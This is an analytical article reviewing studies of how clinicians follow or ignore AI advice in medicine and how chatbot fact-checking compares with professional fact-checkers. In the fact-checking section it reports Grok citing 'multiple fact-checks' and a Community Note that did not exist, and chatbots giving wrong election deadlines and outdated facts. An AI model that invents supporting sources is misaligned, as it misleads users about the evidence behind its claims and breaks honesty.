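The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. The estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so these are not 14 separate confirmations. The adjustment also can't make up for the small number of failures. It removes a reason to think that AI Consult harmed patients but doesn't prove that the tool helped them.

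### A thousand red alerts

The trial also provides some of the clearest evidence of under-reliance outside a laboratory. The panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had shown a red alert, its most serious warning. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (91.8% in total). They were neutral about 40 and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

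Clinicians followed all of the advice in 19.5% of cases, part of it in 57.3%, and none of it in 23.2%. The panel judged that 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

Clinicians rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, so they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions, or more than two-thirds. Similarly, the American doctors who used GPT-5.4 included some of its recommendations in their plans and left out others that were just as sound.

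The panel rated whether the advice was safe and appropriate, so these percentages don't measure how often clinicians adopted correct advice. Advice can be safe and appropriate without adding much. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong. A clinician may also have had a good reason for not following the advice but didn't record it in the notes, such as a patient refusing a test.

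Clinicians probably ignore good advice partly because they are busy, as Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. The advice may also come too late. While developing AI Consult, Korom and colleagues found that by the time a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often explained the plan and felt uncomfortable changing it. They therefore made the software check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on to the next. They also had to show fewer red alerts about missing details of a patient's history, because clinicians start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often.

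An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits, and reviewers saw many cases where correct and useful advice did not change what the clinician did. With the automatic version, clinicians no longer had to ask for advice, but many still did not follow it.

Clinicians in the trial only partly followed most of the urgent advice, so the results can't show how patients would have fared if they had followed all of it. By the panel's ratings, clinicians who fully followed the 1,000 alerts would have acted on 918 pieces of sound advice and 42 that were questionable or unsafe. That seems worthwhile if the errors are minor, but a single dangerous prescription could do more harm than dozens of incomplete examinations.

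## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Few of the red alerts in the Kenyan trial gave bad advice. To study how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers need either more of it or a very large number of cases. Some researchers plant errors in the AI's answers, while others run a real system on hundreds of cases and examine the ones it gets wrong. Published rates of following wrong advice range from 0.2% to 77.5%, with both figures coming from the same trial.

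### What planted errors can show

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate LLM output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside conventional resources. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. The other 22 saw recommendations without errors.

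Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for doctors given the flawed recommendations, compared with 90.5% for the others.

The effect was probably concentrated in the three vignettes where the two groups had different advice. If they did equally well on the three where the advice was the same, the gap on the others must have been about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

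Training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. But the trial can't show how much harm the errors did, because the control group received correct advice. The gap in scores between the groups combines the effect of getting wrong advice with the effect of lacking correct advice.

Suppose that on the three altered vignettes, doctors averaged 85% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. If similar doctors would have scored 62% without AI, the wrong advice did no harm, and the 23-point gap came entirely from the benefit of correct advice. If they would have scored 85% without AI, the correct advice didn't help, and the wrong advice caused the whole gap. If they would have scored 75%, correct advice raised scores by 10 points and wrong advice lowered them by 13. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a third group working without AI.

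In Goh's 2023 experiment, American doctors without AI had a median score of 74%, about the same as the doctors in Pakistan who received wrong advice half the time. This might suggest that most of the gap came from not having correct advice, but the two studies tested different doctors and may have used different cases and scoring.

Qazi's team planned to treat a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias, according to the trial description in Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*. That interpretation counts the loss of helpful advice as bias. The full gap is still useful to a hospital choosing between a more accurate and a less accurate tool, since its doctors would have AI advice either way. But a hospital deciding whether to use AI at all needs to know how its doctors would do without it.

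An advantage of planting errors is that researchers can put them in cases that doctors would normally get right. A real system's errors tend to fall on harder cases, where doctors may go wrong by themselves. The disadvantage is that an assistant that is wrong half the time is much worse than the ones doctors use. The same approach can also test remedies, as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* did with 72 AI-trained physicians.

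### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Unlike Qazi's trial, the August 2026 dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues recorded each doctor's own answer before showing any advice. The wrong advice came from mistakes that a real AI system had made. The system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and answers with the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they read CORA's answer and its passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers had not told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

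The doctors' accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to think, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

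CORA was wrong in 17 of the 23 losses. In the other six, the doctor and CORA had both chosen the right answer, and the doctor then changed to a wrong one.

If the doctors had always followed CORA, they would have answered 644 of 736 questions correctly (87.5%), based on a calculation from the paper's counts. That is about five points better than they did with the final say. CORA was right on 473 of the 521 questions they had first answered correctly and on 171 of the 215 they had first answered wrongly. The doctors overrode CORA correctly 31 times and wrongly 67 times.

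The doctors' opinion of the cited passages strongly predicted whether they switched. The table covers only the decisions in which either the doctor or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| | No passage seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: doctor adopted its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

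The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 79% to 100% for the higher figure and 17% to 53% for the lower one. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The passages may not have caused all of the effect. Doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not assign strong and weak passages at random. A doctor who already doubted her first answer may have been more willing to see support in a vague passage. Chanda and colleagues suggest experiments that pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic.

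Chanda and colleagues found that doctors could not reliably distinguish passages that support an answer from passages that cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. For example, a passage might recommend a drug for a skin condition but not mention that pregnant patients should avoid it. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a famous title could not have influenced the doctors, as it might in ordinary use.

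Even so, trusting answers with apparent support was sensible on average. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support for its answer, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But when an answer that seems supported is wrong, the doctor has little reason to suspect it.

### Two readings of the same image

Before a genetic test on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous. If too few are, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to make this estimate for 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with estimates from an AI program. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second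 countdown.

The researchers used a real image-analysis program, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 decisions made with AI (7%), an expert who had been correct alone switched to the wrong side of the threshold, where the program's estimate also fell. In 29 decisions, the program was correct and an expert who had been wrong alone switched to match it.

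By this measure the program did more harm than good, even though the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points without AI to 12 with it. Both results can be true because the measure counts only changes that cross the threshold. An expert who moves from 70% to 50% when the true figure is 40% becomes much more accurate, but the change doesn't count because both estimates are on the correct side. If the true figure is 24%, moving from 23% to 26% makes an expert only slightly less accurate, but the expert now recommends a test that may fail.

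Experts gave up a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 decisions, both with and without the time pressure of a countdown. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 widely varying cases in each group, chance could explain the difference.

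The full set of decisions provides firmer evidence that experts rely more on the AI when they are short of time. With a countdown, they moved roughly 54% of the way from their own earlier estimate to the AI's, compared with 48% without one. More experienced experts moved less, and those who felt more confident while using the AI moved more.

Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good independent estimates is usually better than either. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, so these experts gave the program more weight than people usually give an adviser. They also moved towards the program's estimate when it was worse than their own, but by less.

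There was also no control group that judged the images twice without AI. An expert who says 24% one week may say 27% two weeks later without any advice, so some of the 38 lost answers and some of the 29 corrections may be ordinary variation.

### Deference and shared error

A clinician and an AI system can give the same wrong answer through deference, where the clinician would have been right alone but followed the AI, or through shared error, where both misjudged the case independently. Taking the AI away would prevent only the mistakes caused by deference.

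In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases once with and once without PulmoFoundation, an AI system trained on lung tissue. The two rounds were four weeks apart, and half of the pathologists had the AI in the first round. The pathologists were right in 83.2% of readings without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI alone was right 97.7% of the time.

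Pathologists could see the AI's prediction in 5,264 readings, and it was wrong in 120 of them. Their diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 (77.5%), but most of these matches don't show deference to the AI, because in 81 of them the same pathologist also got the case wrong without it. In the other 12, or 0.2% of all the readings, the pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it.

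Some of the matches were unavoidable. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, so if the pathologist and the AI were both wrong, they had to agree. Just over half of the shared errors came from the fourth task, in which the pathologist had to say which of five organs a tumour had started in. Some of these errors may still involve deference, because a pathologist who wrongly chose the breast without AI might have switched to the AI's answer of kidney, which was also wrong.

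The same pathologists also read the same cases without AI, which makes the effect of the wrong predictions clearer. By the paper's counts, they were wrong in 86 of the 120 readings (72%) without AI and 94 (78%) with it. With AI, twelve right answers became wrong and four wrong answers became right. The increase in errors could be due to chance, and the 120 readings cover only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists.

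Even the 12 lost answers may not all be due to deference. In 20 other readings, the AI's prediction was correct, but pathologists were wrong with AI and right without it. Following the AI can't explain those, so the pathologists' answers must vary somewhat between rounds.

The dermatology study shows the same pattern. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctor's final answer was wrong in 61 of them. In 44 of those 61, the doctor had been wrong before seeing CORA's answer.

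When a pathologist and an AI system make the same error, the AI may still have done harm. A pathologist with a wrong first impression might look again if a colleague disagreed, but not if an AI system agreed. In the lung trial, average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with AI. That is reasonable given the higher accuracy, but pathologists can't tell which agreements are mistaken. The trial had no group that read the cases twice without AI, so it can't show how many errors pathologists would have corrected if the AI hadn't agreed with them.

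This matters if a hospital uses AI in place of a second opinion. Guo and colleagues propose that when their system confidently predicts cancer, a pathologist could sign off the case without a second pathologist's review. In a separate test on 271 frozen sections, which are read during surgery, 225 cases (83%) would have qualified, and the prediction was wrong in about two of them. That is encouraging, but the test cases came from a hospital that also supplied cases for developing the system.

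Pathologists made far more errors by not following the AI when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. In 324 readings, the AI was right and the pathologist was wrong both with and without it. In 12 readings, the pathologist was right without the AI but followed its wrong prediction.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Participants in these studies could not learn from experience that the AI was unreliable, because nobody told them which answers were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians immediate feedback. They analysed the decisions of 223 physicians, recruited online, in two experiments with an invented disease and drug. Each physician saw 60 patients. A label, supposedly from an AI system, described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether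 to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

The labels were irrelevant because the drug worked equally well for both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

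| | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The false labels could have harmed patients. In the first experiment, a typical physician left 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, which meant six or seven fewer recoveries than if all 30 had received the drug.

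The physicians had evidence against the labels. A typical participant in the first experiment treated 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones, and saw about 70% of each group recover. But following the labels made it harder to discover that they were wrong, because a typical participant left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated and so had less evidence about what happened without the drug.

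The labels explain the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups' ratings, but not why physicians thought a useless drug worked. In the second experiment, physicians left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw around 13 recover anyway, yet gave the drug a rating of 47 for that group. People often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened without it, even when no AI is involved.

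The experiments also do not show that a label from an AI is more persuasive than a label from another source, because neither had a group whose labels came from a doctor or a laboratory test. In an earlier study, the same researchers found a similar pattern in members of the public, whose instructions did not emphasise that the classification came from AI. The researchers measured physicians' general attitudes to AI only in the first experiment, where these attitudes did not predict how often the physicians gave the drug.

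Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and hospitals train doctors to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A doctor might sensibly trust a system supposedly based on thousands of patients over what they saw in 60. But the instructions did not mention any such testing, and they warned that the drug's effectiveness was still unproven.

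### Why no single rate exists

The share of all decisions in which wrong AI advice leads a clinician away from the right answer is the product of three rates: how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right in those cases, and how often the clinician then follows the advice. The dermatology and lung studies include enough counts to calculate each rate.

| | Dermatology | Lung pathology |
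|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
| Clinician right without AI in those cases | 48 of 92 (52%) | 34 of 120 (28%) |
| Clinician then wrong with AI | 17 of 48 (35%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Right answers lost, as a share of all decisions | 2.3% | 0.2% |

Clinicians gave way to wrong advice 35% of the time in both studies, but they gave up correct answers about ten times as often in the dermatology study. This is because CORA was wrong more often than the lung system, and the doctors were more likely to know the right answer when it was wrong. The matching rates are partly luck, since with so few cases either true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The lung study also compared readings made four weeks apart, whereas the dermatologists changed their answers within minutes.

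For this reason, Rosbach's 7% is weak evidence on whether pathologists are more deferential than dermatologists. It is a share of all decisions, and the program made substantial errors on about half of the images, so the pathologists had far more wrong advice to follow than the dermatologists did. Rosbach and colleagues note that their figure falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard's team found in other fields of medicine, and take this as a sign that automation bias is similar across settings. But studies in which clinicians followed wrong advice at very different rates could produce the same overall percentage if their AI systems also had different error rates.

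The other studies also measured different things, so none of these results can be converted into the others. Radiologists in the mammography experiment had low accuracy when the supposed AI was wrong, but they might have misjudged some of those images anyway. Qazi's 14 points are the difference between scores with correct advice and scores with partly wrong advice. Vinas measured how far a false label changed treatment and beliefs, but did not record what each physician would have done with no label.

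A rate measured with one AI system may not hold for its successor either. A better system is wrong less often, and its remaining errors are more likely to be on cases that also mislead clinicians, so it has fewer chances to turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. But clinicians who rarely see it fail may check it less and follow its wrong advice more often. A hospital that upgrades its software would have to measure all three parts of the rate again.

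An assessment of the advice would also have to count the answers it corrects. In the dermatology study, right advice corrected 110 answers, while wrong advice made 17 right answers wrong. In the lung trial, the figures were 473 and 12. In Rosbach's experiment, which used a much less reliable program, experts gained 29 right answers and lost 38. These totals do not weight errors by their harm.

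## How AI verdicts compare with those of professional fact-checkers

Tests of AI fact-checking usually score AI against the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. These professionals often disagree with each other, which makes AI look less accurate than it is. The AI may also have found the fact-checker's article before answering, which would inflate its score.

### Where a fact-check can go wrong

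A fact-checker chooses a claim, finds evidence, weighs it and gives a verdict. An AI system can fail at each step.

Professional fact-checkers look for claims that have spread widely and that they have the evidence and resources to check, as Wack and Warren explain in *Fact-check?* (2026). They mostly publish on false claims, and across 39 fact-checking organisations only 8% of verdicts were "true". A chatbot checks whatever a user sends, in the user's own wording. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes an argument on X about a post comparing the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Grok and the AI search tool Perplexity both endorsed the post. Another user then reworded the question to Perplexity and got a different answer, and a third user wrote a more detailed prompt and got a reply explaining why the comparison might be misleading.

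An AI system may also fail to find the evidence, or cite evidence that doesn't exist. In October 2025, Grok wrongly said that footage used by the American news channel MSNBC was from 2017, citing "multiple fact-checks" and a Community Note. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, there were no such fact-checks, and the note was a proposal that had not passed any checks. Two days later, Grok answered correctly.

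Even with good sources, an AI system can misread what they cover. In one of Full Fact's tests, reporters asked how many migrants had reached the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the tests, explains that Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and wrongly answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result included people who arrived on 1 August.

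Finally, the system has to turn its findings into a verdict. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) point out that fact-checking organisations have no common scale, and that a claim can be technically accurate but still misleading. They tested five models, all now outdated, on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. If the 73% covers only the claims it classified, it gave the right verdict on about 42% of all the claims.

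### Grok and Perplexity on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language requests on X for Grok or Perplexity to check a post. The February 2026 version counts 1,671,841 requests between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren cite, counts 1,555,275. By comparison, Saju and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that fact-checking organisations worldwide publish about 110,000 fact-checks a year.

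Some of these requests came from users who tagged Grok to mock the person who wrote the post rather than to get an answer. Wack and Warren had an LLM classify a separate set of 47,899 requests from early 2026, and it labeled about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. If each side prefers a different bot, the two sides may get different verdicts on the same post. When both bots rated a post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false, and in the remaining third the difference was smaller.

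Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers. In the February version, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. In the latest version, three professionals rated 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

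The gap therefore shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4. More than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers rather than better answers by Grok. The two Grok figures may also come from different versions of Grok. In the February version, the Grok models available through the API, a channel for software developers, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. If the newer figure comes from one of those models, it may overstate how often the replies people see on X agree with fact-checkers.

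### The highest score a bot could get

When two fact-checkers give different verdicts, a bot can't agree with both, so even the best possible bot would score below 100%. The table shows what happens on a single post, assuming that all three professionals rated every post.

| The three verdicts | Pairs of fact-checkers who agree | Most fact-checkers a bot can agree with |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
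| Two the same | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All different | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The 59.3% agreement between fact-checkers could mean that they were unanimous on 39% of posts and split two to one on the other 61%. A bot that always matched the majority verdict would then score about 80%. Or they might have been unanimous on 59.3% of posts and given three different verdicts on each of the rest, in which case no bot could score more than about 73%. The highest possible score is therefore somewhere between 73% and 80%, not 100%, which makes Grok's 57.9% a better result than it looks.

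But similar agreement rates do not show that Grok was as reliable as a fact-checker. Two fact-checkers may disagree over whether a post is "false" or "misleading", while Grok may call the same post true. Both cases count equally as disagreements in a simple agreement rate, which also does not show who was right.

Researchers could score the bots only on posts where all the fact-checkers agreed. A wrong answer on those posts would be a clearer sign of a fault in the bot, but they are also the posts that least need an arbiter.

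### Disagreement among newer models

Lenz runs a platform that checks claims. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, its researchers took 1,000 claims that users had submitted since May 2026 and asked five models with web search to rate each on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. All five returned a usable verdict on 997 claims, with Claude Opus 4.8 used where Fable 5 failed to answer.

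Lenz's headline is that top AI models disagree on 63% of real fact-checks. The full results are less dramatic.

| Largest gap between any two of the five verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One step, such as "true" and "mostly true" | 40% |
| Two steps | 12% |
| Three steps | 8% |
| "True" and "false" | 3% |

The 63% includes every claim on which even one model differed from the others by a single step, so adding a sixth model could only raise it. Lenz also reports that pairs of models chose the same label 63% of the time on average, ranging from 49% to 76% depending on the pair. That average is close to the agreement among the fact-checkers in Renault's study, although the claims and scales were different.

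Other choices also affected the result. The models could not decline to judge a claim, so some had to give a verdict they might otherwise have withheld. On the other hand, Lenz removed emotional and ambiguous language from the claims and gave every model the same text. Ordinary users word their questions differently, so they may see more disagreement than Lenz did.

Lenz has an interest in the result, because people who distrust a single chatbot's verdict have more reason to use a fact-checking platform. The study also had no reference answers, so it can't show which model was right or how often all five were wrong. But on each of the 34 claims that one model called true and another called false, at least one model was badly wrong, provided the claim had a definite answer.

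The models disagreed most about health claims, with at least one dissenting on 75% of them. They rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, so a user who asks only one model would have little warning that another would disagree.

### PolitiFact's claims, with and without the answer

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 with PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Each model received 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024, along with the name of whoever made each one. For each claim, the model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that it lacked enough information.

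DeVerna and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. For each label, precision (*P*) is how often PolitiFact used the label when the model did, and recall (*R*) is how often the model used it when PolitiFact did. The label's F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro F1 is the average over the six labels. Because rare labels count as much as common ones, a model can't score well just by calling almost everything false. A perfect score is 1, and choosing labels at random would give at most about 0.17.

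Without web search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models designed to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. These scores are poor, but the task was strict, since choosing "mostly true" instead of "true" counted as an error. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the much older GPT-3 correctly judged nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only options were true and false.

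Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models, raising GPT-4o's by 0.50. But 44% to 46% of their answers linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim they were checking, which gave the verdict they were graded against. Google's search models did worse than the same models without search and almost never cited a source.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database of 24,451. A search program picked the summaries that best matched each claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90, up from 0.27 without them, according to the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The summaries raised scores by an average of 233% across all the models.

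DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search program included the right summary in its top six for 98% of claims. A model could therefore score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. This is useful, because politicians repeat claims that fact-checkers have already checked, but it doesn't show that the models could have reached the same verdicts from the evidence.

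A fairer test of reasoning would remove the verdicts from the summaries and keep PolitiFact's articles out of the search results. Quelle and Bovet's *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) kept those articles out when testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search still improved the models' true-or-false verdicts. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, accuracy ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the label. So even these old models could make some use of evidence from outside PolitiFact, but they had trouble with the scale's finer distinctions.

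### Questions about the day's news

Newer chatbots are good at finding facts that a journalist has just published. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about that day's articles from six regional BBC News services, 2,100 questions in total. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

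These scores depend partly on the format, because the four answer options give a chatbot clues about what to look for. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower in a parallel test without the options. The BBC is also easier to find than most news sources, though some AI companies may avoid its site because it restricts automated copying.

The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers, and in more than 70% of these, the chatbot first failed to find the right source. It found nothing relevant enough in 38.8% and answered from a different source on the same topic in another 32.7%. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Average accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. When the chatbots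 did find the right source, they almost always answered correctly.

The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. The researchers altered one detail in some of the questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%, while Grok 4's was the highest, at 70%. But Grok 4 explicitly flagged only 59% of the false details. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80%, though it gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Flagging the false detail matters more to someone who wants to know whether a post is true, so the most accurate chatbot may not be the best fact-checker.

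Each of these questions had an answer in a BBC article, so the audit measures how well chatbots find and read recent news, which is only part of judging a disputed claim.

### How auditors count errors

Forum AI audited chatbots' answers about the 2026 US midterm elections in two tests. In May, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. In the later test, of eight chatbots, nearly 40% of answers about elections contained errors, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*.

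An October study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy, found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers from seven chatbots. Counting misleading claims as well raised the figure to 10.9%, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

The 90% figure is a poor measure of accuracy because it combines three kinds of failure. An answer can be correct and still fail if Forum AI objects to its sources or considers it slanted. If the 90% and 36% figures cover the same answers, more than half of the election answers failed without containing a factual error.

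Counting answers with at least one error also penalises long answers. If each statement independently has a 96% chance of being right, about a third of answers with ten statements would contain an error (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%), compared with 4% of answers with only one. The two audits also used different questions and chatbots, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

Forum AI is a startup that evaluates AI models, so it benefits when companies believe their models need more testing, but this doesn't make its examples wrong. In one of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. An error like this can stop someone from voting, even if the rest of the answer is correct.

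An average over several chatbots can also hide large differences between them. In the October study, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had used its API for part of the study. The nonprofit said its comparison of the API and the website produced similar results.

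### Before and after a human checks the claim

The most useful test of an arbiter is to have it judge claims before anyone has published a verdict on them. Full Fact's trial, in which reporters questioned chatbots just before publishing, came close to this. Of the 39 major errors it lists, 33 came from before publication, and 27 of those were about pictures or videos, such as footage of Spanish football fans that Grok and one Gemini model took for a protest in Albania. The PolitiFact and Lenz studies tested only written claims, so they provide little evidence about this kind of work. OpenAI's objection that Full Fact supplied links instead of the actual images matters more because so many of the errors were about visual material, and a chatbot that can't open a picture has to guess from the text around it.

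Full Fact repeated its questions after publication. All the chatbots that had been wrong about the fake aeroplane window corrected themselves, as did those that had mistaken a Bengali-language Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Other errors remained. Grok still treated an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real. It also dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

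As a fact-checker, Full Fact benefits from evidence that chatbots depend on fact-checkers, so it is not a neutral party either. Still, the company NewsGuard saw the same change during the midterm campaign. A video, probably altered with AI, made a baseless accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. UA.News reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation at first. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools cited them. Microsoft said that reliable information was lacking at the time of the first test.

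Chatbots look much better on claims already known to be false. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. But the testers could only include stories that someone had already established were false.

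Chatbots can give outdated answers even after the correct information has been published. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But TRT Haber reports that on 15 September DeepSeek's answer still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly gave the women's 2025 victory on some days and 2022 on others.

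People on X tend to ask Grok about posts before a human verdict is available. In Wack and Warren's sample, users asked about 29,294 posts. Only 55 of these displayed a Community Note before the first sampled request, and 968 had one by the time the researchers collected the data. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. Professionals may have already checked some of the same claims elsewhere, but Grok often had to answer without a note to rely on.

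An invented example shows how much this can affect an accuracy score. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of claims that a fact-checker has already covered and 60% of new ones. It scores 88.5% on a test set in which 95% of the claims have already been covered. It would score 66% on claims sent by users if only 20% of those had been covered. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that their models might do worse on breaking news, because most of the claims they used predated the test.

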